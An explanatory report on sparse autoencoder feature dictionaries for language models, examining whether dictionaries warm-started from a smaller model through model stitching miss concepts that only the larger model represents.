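# Do feature dictionaries started from smaller models miss concepts that only larger models represent?

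## What is a feature dictionary, and what is a warm start?

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions that interpretability researchers use to describe a neural network's internal activity in terms people can understand. They usually get one by training a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the activity of the model they want to study. This training takes a lot of compute for a large language model. One way to reduce the compute is a warm start, in which training begins from a smaller model's existing dictionary instead of from random weights. But starting from that dictionary might also keep the new one close to what the smaller model represents, so that it misses concepts present only in the larger model.

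### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a vector for each token, which is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the picture that most dictionary work relies on. In this picture, each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". A concept, in this sense, is something the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

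A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must therefore let some directions overlap, and this is called superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Place three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

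$$w_1=(1,\,0),\qquad w_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Suppose only the concept on $w_1$ is present, at strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). We read the concepts back by taking the inner product of the activation with each direction, which gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference. Replacing negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU) removes them and leaves 2, 0 and 0, the correct strengths.

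If the concepts on $w_1$ and $w_2$ are both present at strength 2, the activation is (1, √3) and the readings are 1, 1 and −2. The ReLU sets the −2 to zero, and the two concepts that are present each come out at half their true strength. If all three concepts are equally present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish that input from one that contains none of them.

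So the arrangement works as long as the concepts seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When the features were almost always present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% absence they stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% they stored all five, as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions can fit far more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. For the same reason, researchers can't tell how many concepts a layer represents from its width, and they have to estimate the directions from data.

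### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It does so in two steps:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes $z$ by taking the inner product of $x$ with each of many encoder directions, adding a bias to each result, and applying a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The decoder then multiplies each of a second set of directions by the corresponding entry of $z$ and adds them up to produce the reconstruction $\hat x$. A latent is one unit of this network, with an encoder direction for detection and a decoder direction for reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the reconstruction loss $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ small. In the plane above, an SAE with three latents whose encoder and decoder directions equal $w_1$, $w_2$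 and $w_3$ would reconstruct every single-concept activation perfectly.

Much of the literature uses "feature" for both latents and concepts. They need separate names here because this report is about concepts that may have no corresponding latent.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original design uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds an L1 penalty to the loss, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, which is the sum of the latent values times a constant. The penalty pushes weak latents to zero, but it also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the others to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, mostly uses JumpReLU,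 which gives each latent its own learned threshold, keeps values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Its penalty is on the number of active latents rather than their values.

### Dead latents, explained variance and matching

Some latents stop activating during training. An inactive latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to change it, and it stays inactive. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. They found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, and they cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. They greatly reduced the number of dead latents by starting each encoder direction equal to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on whatever the live ones leave unreconstructed. With both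 changes, only 7% of latents were dead in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

The usual measure of a dictionary's accuracy is explained variance. It is one minus the ratio of the SAE's mean squared error to the error of always guessing the average activation, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This number is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has an entry for a particular concept. A concept that appears on one token in 100,000, and is about as strong as a typical activation when present, accounts for roughly a thousandth of one percent of the variance. If a dictionary lacked that concept, the score could change only in the fifth decimal place. Variance also doesn't measure how important a direction is to the model. Shi and colleagues describe a dictionary with 593 latents clustered around a single high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the model's output beyond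 the first token. A dictionary whose training also took the model's output into account had two latents around that direction.

To check whether two dictionaries contain the same latent, researchers compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, count two latents as a match at 0.7 or above, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. A match this close is unlikely to arise by chance, because two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The paper's method allows several latents in one dictionary to share the same nearest partner in the other, but requiring one-to-one pairs gave almost the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978.

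A latent can match a concept's direction and still fail to detect the concept. In a synthetic test that Shi and colleagues review, 22 latents matched a true concept's direction with a cosine above 0.90, but two of them never activated when the concept was present. In a degraded dictionary, the number of such failures rose as high as 17. Cosine matching also requires both dictionaries to describe the same activation space, and dictionaries for a small and a large model describe different ones.

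### Training from scratch and training from a warm start

Training a dictionary from scratch begins with random decoder directions, and everything the dictionary learns comes from the activations of the model under study. A warm start begins instead with directions already learned in another training run.

Warm starts are common between closely related models. McDougall and colleagues made dictionaries for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by continuing to train the ones for the corresponding base models. They also built dictionaries that span several layers from single-layer ones. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) similarly describes an SAE for the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that was trained further on activations from the chat version. In these chat cases, the two models are the same size. Starting from a smaller model also requires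 a learned map between the two activation spaces, called a stitch, because the activations differ in dimension.

A warm start is attractive because training feature dictionaries can take a lot of compute and storage. For the first Gemma Scope suite, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models the suite covers, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Its successor involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement (2025). These requirements also grow with the size of the model under study. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error, and that dictionaries with more latents need more tokens before training converges.

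Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, measured how much computation a warm start saves when going from a smaller model to a larger one. They used two models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters. The larger model's warm-started dictionary reached an explained variance of around 90% with 30 to 50% fewer arithmetic operations than one trained from scratch, even counting the operations for the stitch. The stitch took about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full SAE run on the larger model.

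Their compute count leaves out training the small model's dictionary, which took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than half of a full run on the larger model. At these sizes, then, a warm start saves compute only for someone who already has the small dictionary or wants both. Chen and colleagues also ended up with more dead latents after a warm start, because latents that were dead in the old dictionary tended to stay dead in the new one. They had left out the extra loss term that revives dead latents, and did not test whether restoring it would help.

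### What counts as a miss

A dictionary can miss a concept in three ways.

The simplest way a dictionary can miss a concept is to have no latent that responds to it. McDougall and colleagues treat it as established that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and list measuring how much is missed as an open problem.

Two concepts can also share a latent. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives a minimal example with two concepts, on the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two latents. One latent has encoder direction (1, 1) and decoder direction (½, ½), and the other is dead. Whichever concept is present, the live latent takes the value 1 and the reconstruction is (½, ½), so you can tell from its activation that one of the concepts is present, but not which one. Shi and colleagues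 report that dictionaries with too few latents tend to merge concepts that often occur together, because merging them lowers the reconstruction error.

A concept can also be spread over several latents, none of which represents it alone. Shi and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, one yes-or-no fact about position in a sentence was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident theme. In a milder form, known as absorption, a latent represents a concept but fails to activate on some examples of it. One latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B activates on words that begin with S but not on "short", where a latent specific to that word carries the information instead. Splitting is not always a fault, since narrower latents may reflect narrower concepts in the model, but the training objective can reward it even where no such structure exists. On artificial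 data made of two clusters, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents achieved a better combined score for error and sparsity than the best possible dictionary with two.

Dictionaries trained from scratch also have dead latents, merged latents and missing concepts. The researchers who built the one with 34 million latents expected the model to have orders of magnitude more features than the dictionary captured. A concept missing from a warm-started dictionary therefore counts against the warm start only if training from scratch, with the same number of latents and the same training budget, would have found it. The results of training from scratch vary with the random starting weights, so the fair comparison is with several such runs.

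The training budgets need to be equal because the saving that Chen and colleagues measured comes from stopping early, once the warm-started dictionary reaches a given explained variance. A dictionary stopped at that point has had less training on the larger model than one trained from scratch. If rare concepts are learned last, those are the ones it would miss, and the cause would be the shorter training rather than the warm start. With equal budgets, the warm-started dictionary could even do better, because it doesn't have to relearn what the two models share.

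### Three questions and an auditor

Scale-only concepts are concepts that the larger model represents and the smaller one does not. If the larger model merely represents the same concepts more precisely, a warm-started dictionary has no scale-only concepts to miss.

For a warm start to cause missed concepts, it must also affect the final dictionary. A warm-started dictionary may stay close to the smaller model's concepts because it began there, which can be called anchoring, or further training may remove the starting point's influence. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) contains a small synthetic case of the second outcome, in which an SAE's decoder was the starting point for a different dictionary-learning algorithm. The warm start began with a score of 0.87 for agreement with the true concepts and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds. A random start began at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds to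 reach 0.94, and both then converged to the same solution. The case is encouraging but easy, since nothing in it corresponds to a larger model with concepts of its own.

Finally, would anyone notice? Explained variance, as the arithmetic above shows, can look excellent while a rare concept has no latent.

For many uses, a gap in the dictionary is harmless. A researcher who wants to strengthen or suppress one known concept needs only the latent for that concept. Gaps matter more in auditing. McDougall and colleagues list checking whether a model is pursuing hidden goals among the uses they hope for, and Google DeepMind presents coverage of its larger models as essential for studying behaviours that appear only at scale. If an auditor searches a dictionary for an unwanted concept and finds nothing, how strongly this suggests that the model does not represent the concept depends on the dictionary's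 coverage. The inference is weakest for a concept that the smaller model never had.

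## How is a small model's dictionary moved into a larger model?

How much an auditor loses by using a warm start depends partly on what the new dictionary contains before it is trained on the larger model. Chen and colleagues developed a procedure that determines those contents exactly. They learn two maps between the models' activation spaces, then use algebra to calculate the new dictionary's initial weights.

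### Two maps and a four-term loss

Call the smaller model A and the larger one B. For the same token in the same text, A computes an activation $h_A$ with $d_A$ numbers at one layer, and B computes an activation $h_B$ with $d_B$ numbers at another. The stitch has one map up and one map down:

$$T_\uparrow(h_A)=P_\uparrow h_A+c_\uparrow,\qquad T_\downarrow(h_B)=P_\downarrow h_B+c_\downarrow$$

Each map is affine, meaning it multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. It can rotate, stretch, flatten and shift a space, but not bend it. A direction in one model therefore becomes a single direction in the other, unless the matrix sends it to zero.

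Chen and colleagues train both maps together on a loss with four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal L={}&\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\,h_B\big)+\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\,h_A\big)\\&+\alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\,h_A\big)+\alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\,h_B\big)\end{aligned}$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms measure the error in predicting each model's activation from the other's. The last two measure how much an activation changes when it is mapped into the other model's space and back, and α sets their weight. The researchers tried several values of α and chose 1. The fourth term matters most for dictionaries, because a transferred dictionary maps B's activations down into A's space and back up.

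Preserving whatever accounts for most of the variance reduces squared error the most. Chen and colleagues point out that features tied to sentence structure are active often, so training the stitch with this loss strongly favours preserving them. The stitch could therefore map a rare concept badly without noticeably increasing the loss.

The method also requires choosing one layer from each model. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in A and compare it with every layer in B using singular vector canonical correlation analysis. This technique reduces each layer's activations to their main directions of variance, then measures how strongly the best-matching combinations of those directions correlate. They choose the layer of B with the highest average correlation. This pairs layer 3 of Pythia-70m with layer 4 of Pythia-160m, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of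 Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. Choosing the most similar layer is sensible if the aim is a good transfer, but it may steer the experiment away from the layers where B differs most from A, where concepts that only the larger model represents would be easiest to find.

The researchers train the stitch on 180,000 samples of ordinary web text and leave out special tokens. They suspect this is why instruction-following steering vectors transferred poorly between the chat versions of Gemma, since the markers that separate chat turns never occur in the stitch's training data. A dictionary moved with such a stitch would start weakest on the chat-formatted text that an auditor is likely to care about.

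To test the maps, Chen and colleagues ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the activation into the other model, and used its later layers to finish the prediction. They measured next-token cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. Starting in the smaller model, A, and finishing in the larger model, B, gave a loss of 3.99 for Pythia, compared with 3.60 for A alone. The loss was 3.28 for Gemma, compared with 2.52 for A alone, and 3.08 for GPT-2, compared with 3.07. The hybrid therefore never outperformed the smaller model, as you'd expect if the map can't supply information that A never computed.

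### Why the result is itself an SAE

The simplest way to use A's dictionary on B would be to map B's activation down, apply the SAE there, and map the reconstruction back up. Written out with the SAE from the previous section, that is:

$$T_\uparrow\big(\text{SAE}(T_\downarrow(h_B))\big)=P_\uparrow\Big[W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(P_\downarrow h_B+c_\downarrow)+b_{\text{enc}}\big)+b_{\text{dec}}\Big]+c_\uparrow$$

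Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$\underbrace{(P_\uparrow W_{\text{dec}})}_{W'_{\text{dec}}}\;\sigma\big(\underbrace{(W_{\text{enc}}P_\downarrow)}_{W'_{\text{enc}}}\,h_B+\underbrace{W_{\text{enc}}c_\downarrow+b_{\text{enc}}}_{b'_{\text{enc}}}\big)+\underbrace{P_\uparrow b_{\text{dec}}+c_\uparrow}_{b'_{\text{dec}}}$$

This has the form of an SAE on B, with new weights, because everything outside σ is affine and composing two affine maps gives another affine map. The function σ itself does not change, so the new dictionary has the same number of latents as the old one, and each new latent comes from one old latent. Its decoder direction is the old latent's decoder direction multiplied by $P_\uparrow$.

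The derivation also explains the round-trip terms in the loss. If the SAE reconstructs A's activations well, applying it between the two maps changes little, so the output of the whole path is close to $T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B))$. How well the path reconstructs $h_B$ then depends on how well $T_\uparrow$ undoes $T_\downarrow$.

### The rank limit

The two maps can't undo each other completely, because A's space is smaller. Pythia-70m has activations of 512 numbers and Pythia-160m has activations of 768. Every latent in the transferred dictionary, however many there are, receives only the 512 numbers in $P_\downarrow h_B$, so at least 256 dimensions of B's space have no effect on any latent. The decoder's directions all lie in a subspace of at most 512 dimensions, and outside that subspace the dictionary can add only a constant. Both $W'_{\text{enc}}$ and $W'_{\text{dec}}$ therefore have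 rank at most 512. The corresponding limits are 768 of 1,024 dimensions for the GPT-2 pair and 2,304 of 3,584 for the Gemma pair.

Suppose the small model is the plane with three concepts from the previous section, and the larger model adds a third dimension. The map up appends a zero, and the map down deletes the third number. If the larger model has a new concept along the direction (0, 0, 1), its activation at strength 2 is (0, 0, 2). The map down turns this into (0, 0), so no latent activates and the dictionary misses the concept.

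If the new concept lies along a slanted direction, (1, 0, 1)/√2, then at strength 2 the activation is about (1.41, 0, 1.41), which maps down to (1.41, 0). The latent for the first concept takes the value 1.41 and the other two stay at zero. Someone reading the dictionary would conclude that the first concept was present.

The slanted case is probably closer to what happens in a real model. A random direction in 768 dimensions has on average two thirds of its squared length inside any given 512-dimensional subspace, so the best decoder direction in that subspace has a cosine of about 0.82 with it. That is above the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require for a match, so the rank limit by itself would rarely make the dictionary miss a concept. But scale-only concepts may not point in random directions relative to this subspace, because the stitch learned it from what the two models have in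 common.

All of this concerns the starting weights. Training on B can change them, and whether it removes the limit is a separate matter.

### How good is the transferred dictionary before training?

Chen and colleagues scored each dictionary twice, first on the model it came from and then, with no further training, on the larger model. They report unexplained variance (one minus explained variance) and the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. The last column below, from their stitch test, gives the rise in loss when B's activation goes down and back up through the maps with no SAE in between.

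| Model pair | Unexplained variance, own model → larger model | Rise in loss, own model → larger model | Rise in loss from the maps alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.17 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 → 0.39 | 0.08 → 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.30 |

A transferred dictionary that leaves 52% of the variance unexplained is far from usable in the larger model, but it is better than a random one and gives training a starting point.

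Chen and colleagues offer the rank limit as a partial explanation, but judging from their figures, it seems to be a small part for two of the three pairs. The round trip through the maps passes through the same narrow space, and for Pythia it raises loss by only 0.15. The small dictionary raises loss by 0.36 on its own model, so the sum is 0.51, far short of the observed 2.16. For GPT-2 the sum is 0.12, against an observed 0.96. The sum comes close only for Gemma, at 0.80 against 0.85. These errors needn't simply add, so the comparison is rough, but something else is clearly raising the loss for Pythia and GPT-2.

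The most likely cause is that B's activation, once mapped down, differs from the activations the small dictionary was trained on. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) offers a way to see this difference. It fits affine maps between Qwen3-1.7B and two larger models of the same family, then measures how much of the larger model's variance two routes recover. Mapping the 1.7B model's activation up recovers 0.44 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.50 for a 30B model. Mapping the larger model's activation down and then up again recovers 0.58 and 0.69. Both routes end with the same upward map, so the additional variance must come from information that remains in the larger model's activation after it is mapped down and that the smaller model's activation lacks. A transferred dictionary therefore receives some information specific to the larger model but has no latents made for it.

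An affine map doesn't always lose this much. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes five small transformers of the same size that differ only in their training seed. An SAE from one of them reconstructed the internal activations of the others worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation of those activations, the same SAE came within 0.025 explained variance of its score on its own model. The five models share their embeddings, which makes them unusually easy to align. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the loss in the table comes from differences between small and large models, in width or in what they represent, and less from using simple maps.

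### What the warm start saves

Even from such a poor start, training on Pythia-160m reached about 90% explained variance with the 30 to 50% saving described earlier. The abstract of the published version, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), gives the saving as 50%, the top of that range.

The stitch itself takes about 1% of the compute of a full training run for a dictionary with 32,768 latents. The compute for the stitch doesn't depend on the number of latents, but the compute for training the SAE does. With 4,096 latents, a full run would take roughly an eighth as many operations, so the stitch would take nearly a tenth as much compute as that run. The researchers found that for small dictionaries the stitch could use more compute than it saved.

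If someone needs dictionaries for both models, saving 30 to 50% on a full run for the larger model would cut the total by 18 to 30%.

These counts assume that the activations of both models are already stored. Computing them requires running the language models over the training text, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. A warm start that stops early needs fewer activations from B, so the true saving could be larger than reported. But training the stitch requires activations from both models on the same text, which reduces the saving.

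### Inherited dead latents

The extra dead latents in the warm-started dictionaries follow almost directly from the derivation. A latent is dead in the small model's dictionary when its encoder direction never produces a large enough value on A's activations to activate it. In the transferred dictionary, the latent computes the same quantity on $T_\downarrow(h_B)$, which the stitch is trained to make resemble $h_A$, so the latent stays dead if the resemblance is good.

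Transfer can pass on dead latents from the small model's dictionary. In the table, the share of dead latents in the transferred dictionaries fell from 5.2% to 2.9% for Pythia and rose from 1.5% to 3.5% for Gemma, but those transfers started from existing dictionaries with few dead latents. For the compute experiment, Chen and colleagues trained their own small dictionaries without the loss term that revives dead latents, because it would have complicated the operation count. The larger of these dictionaries had more dead latents to pass on.

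The from-scratch runs also had the advantage of starting with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, one of the two measures that Gao and colleagues found to keep latents alive. A transferred dictionary loses this property even if the original had it, because the encoder goes through $P_\downarrow$ and the decoder through $P_\uparrow$.

Dead latents matter for scale-only concepts because they can't represent anything new. If two dictionaries have 32,768 latents each but one has several thousand more dead ones, that dictionary has less room for concepts the larger model adds. It could miss some for that reason alone, even without any anchoring. A fair test of warm starts would first have to restore the missing loss term.

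### Do the two training curves cross?

A 50% saving at one threshold leaves open what happens with longer training. Chen and colleagues fitted a simple law to each type of start, using dictionaries with between 4,096 and 65,536 latents:

$$L(C)\approx A\,C^{-\beta}$$

Here L is the lowest reconstruction loss reached with compute C. A larger β means that the loss falls faster as compute grows.

| Larger model | Start | A | β |
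|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | from scratch | 41.2 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160m | warm | 18.5 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 medium | from scratch | 42.3 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 medium | warm | 5.0 | 0.10 |

For both models the warm start has the smaller A, which gives it a head start, and also the smaller β, which means it improves more slowly. Two such curves must cross. Setting them equal gives

$$C^*=\left(\frac{A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{warm}}}\right)^{1/(\beta_{\text{scratch}}-\beta_{\text{warm}})}$$

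For Pythia this is (41.2/18.5)^50, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. For GPT-2 it is (42.3/5.0)^20, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁸. The unit is presumably single arithmetic operations. Chen and colleagues plot the Pythia curves on their conference poster from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations, with unexplained variance between 0.1 and 0.6. The from-scratch law gives an unexplained variance of 0.24 at 10¹⁴ operations and 0.08 at 10¹⁷, which roughly fits the plotted range.

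Taken literally, the two Pythia laws imply that training from scratch would overtake the warm start at about twice the compute of a full run with 32,768 latents. The saving would shrink well before that point, with a warm start needing 51% less compute to reach 85% explained variance, 29% less to reach 90%, and 13% less to reach 92%. Warm starts would then be less useful to anyone who wants a thorough dictionary, since that requires long training.

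But I wouldn't put any weight on the crossing point, and

 the rounding of the exponents is the first reason. The table gives β to two decimals, so the true difference for Pythia could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03. At 0.03 the curves cross near 4 × 10¹¹ operations, and at 0.01 they cross near 6 × 10³⁴. The plotted curves rule out the low end, because the warm start is ahead over the range that Chen and colleagues tested. The high end is more compute than anyone will ever spend on a dictionary. For GPT-2 the gap between the exponents is wider and the same calculation gives a range from about 3 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10²³, which is still nearly eight orders of magnitude.

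The fitted lines could also cross when the real curves don't. If a warm start were equivalent to exactly 3 × 10¹⁵ operations of from-scratch training and had no other effect, its loss would always be a little lower than the loss from scratch, with the gap shrinking over time. But a straight line through that curve at 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations on a log-log plot would have an exponent β of 0.11 instead of 0.16. It would cross the from-scratch law at about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, just past the last point. So even a warm start that never makes the loss worse would produce a smaller β.

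A harmful warm start would also produce a smaller β. A fuller law is $L(C)\approx L_\infty+AC^{-\beta}$, where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however long training continues. If warm-started runs levelled off at a higher $L_\infty$, fitting them without that term would give a smaller β. Chen and colleagues left the term out because they had too few high-compute runs to estimate it. They argue that this doesn't harm the comparison because, in theory, the remaining loss is the same for every starting point.

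The best possible dictionary of a given size doesn't depend on where training begins, but a training run may not reach it. If the dictionary is held fixed, finding the sparse latent values for an activation is a convex problem, so every start is guaranteed to reach the same optimum. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested this case and found that warm and cold starts gave identical scores after 100 iterations. Training an SAE has no such guarantee, because it changes the dictionary and the encoder together, and that problem isn't convex.

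Even if warm-started and from-scratch dictionaries reached the same final loss, the warm-started one could still miss concepts, because two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well with different latents and a rare concept barely affects the loss. Chen and colleagues compared each latent's final direction with its starting direction and found that warm-started latents moved less. They did not compare the two finished dictionaries with each other, so their experiments can't show whether both contain the same concepts. Testing that would require matching the warm-started latents against those of several from-scratch runs, then checking whether the concepts found only from scratch are ones that the smaller model lacks.

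### Later uses of the maps

Work from 2026 has studied the maps between models more than the warm start. Tedeschini's University of Bologna master's thesis, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, extends stitching to models from different families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The hybrid models work, with performance losses comparable to those from stitching within a family. The thesis evaluates them on next-token loss and standard benchmarks, which provide little evidence about dictionaries.

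Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found that a map between models can fit well and still fail in use. They trained a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, and its outputs had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's real activations. When they replaced the larger model's activations with the mapped ones while it answered questions, the share of answers containing the correct phrase fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, or to 0.8% when they also corrected the length of the vectors. Putting the model's own activations back through the same code changed nothing, so the procedure didn't cause the drop. A cosine of 0.97 leaves out about 6% of a vector's squared length, and that part evidently contained information the larger model needed. However, the models were already bad at the task, and the experiment covers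 only one layer and one pair of models. The map can also be less accurate when it is used for a warm start, because training can correct errors in the starting dictionary.

It is also unclear how well the method works across a wide gap in size. Chen and colleagues trained warm-started dictionaries only for Pythia-160m and GPT-2 medium, each two to three times the size of the smaller model it was paired with. For Gemma, they transferred the dictionary but did not train it further. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports that circuits, which are groups of components that produce a particular behaviour, became harder to transfer between models as the difference in size grew, and that going from small to large was often harder than the reverse. If the same is true of dictionaries, transfer across wider gaps would be harder than it was for Pythia.

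*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) goes further and uses a single TopK SAE in a space shared by several models, with a pair of adapters for each model that map into and out of that space. The shared SAE keeps 93.8 to 98.8% of the benefit that separately trained SAEs have over replacing the activation with zeros. This measure is lenient because zeroing an activation greatly raises the model's loss. Suppose that zeroing raised the next-token loss by 10 and a separate SAE raised it by 0.2. A shared SAE that kept 95% of the benefit would raise it by about 0.7, more than three times as much as the separate SAE. One of the models, OLMo, was added after the SAE was finished, and only its adapters were trained, so concepts found only in OLMo cannot have shaped any of the SAE's latents.

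Vitenko's experiment comes closest to showing what a reader built for a small model misses in a larger one. The reader is a pair of models. One describes an activation of Qwen3-1.7B in words, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. The pair recovers 63% of the variance in Qwen3-1.7B's activations. Through the affine maps, without retraining, it recovers 33% for the 8B model and 39% for the 30B model.

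Vitenko also looked at about 964 points per model where the small and the large model had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the descriptions captured what was specific to the larger model, they should have differed in the same direction. They did so only weakly, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.19 for the 8B model, depending on how Vitenko scored them. Comparing the mapped activations directly gave a correlation of 0.38, so the map preserved some information specific to the larger model that the small model's reader then left out of its descriptions. An important difference with a warm start is that the dictionary continues training on the larger model.

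## Do larger models hold concepts that smaller ones lack?

Larger models probably hold some concepts that smaller ones lack, but nobody has a reliable count of them. Much of the apparent evidence for such concepts has another explanation.

Some researchers expect good models to converge on the same representations, so that a larger model mostly holds sharper versions of what a smaller one holds. Others expect scale to add new and more specific concepts.

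### Why models might converge, and why they might not

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, state the case for convergence in a form that applies directly to dictionaries. They suppose that there is one universal set of features, and that every model trained on the same data holds a projection of it. For a smaller model A and a larger model B:

$$h_A=P_A^{\top}W_U^{\top}c(x)+b_A,\qquad h_B=P_B^{\top}W_U^{\top}c(x)+b_B$$

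The rows of $W_U$ are the directions of the universal features in a D-dimensional space. The sparse vector $c(x)$ gives the strength of each feature in the text x, and $P_A$ and $P_B$ project the universal space into each model's activations. If both models use the same features at the same strengths, an affine map can approximately turn $h_A$ into $h_B$, and a stitch relies on this.

Scale-only concepts are still possible under this hypothesis. D is larger than the width of either model, so $P_A$ must map some directions of the universal space to zero. A feature along one of those directions does not appear in the smaller model's activations. If $P_B$ preserves that feature, it is a scale-only concept, even though it belongs to the universal set.

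Bello and colleagues tested the hypothesis with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They used an affine map to transfer a vector for talking about dogs from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B, and the larger model then wrote about a dog-catcher. They also found a roughly linear relation between the decoder directions of the two models' dictionaries. The steering result is the better evidence, because the calculation behind the linear relation relies on both dictionaries listing their latents in the same order, which separate training does not ensure.

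A broader version of the idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, holds that as models of all kinds become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way. Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the evidence for it in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), model size and the way researchers combine scores across layers can both inflate measured similarity. After a correction for chance, the trend towards a similar overall geometry largely disappeared, but larger models still matched more closely in which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, so whether overall geometry converges remains an open question.

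Even a clear answer would say little about scale-only concepts, because rare concepts barely affect these scores, just as they barely affect explained variance.

Under superposition, a wider model has room for more features, so it should represent some that a narrower one lacks. Those would tend to be rare and specific concepts.

### Structural and semantic latents

Chen and colleagues found a pattern that seems to fit this. To sort a small model's latents into structural and semantic ones, they had another language model rewrite each sentence five times, keeping the structure but changing the meaning. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A latent counted as structural if it activated somewhere in the original and all five rewrites, as one for the last comma in a list would. The rest counted as semantic, including any latent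 for food, since it would activate in only some of the versions.

The researchers then measured how well each latent kept its role after they transferred it to the larger model. For every token, they multiplied the latent's activation by its direct effect on the score of the actual next token, then correlated this product between the two models. In the main test, from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended either to transfer well or to fail.

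Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific semantic directions, while the structural core stays similar. The experiment can't show this directly because every latent in it comes from the small model's dictionary. A latent that fails to transfer is evidence about something the small model has, and a concept that only the larger model represents could not appear in the test.

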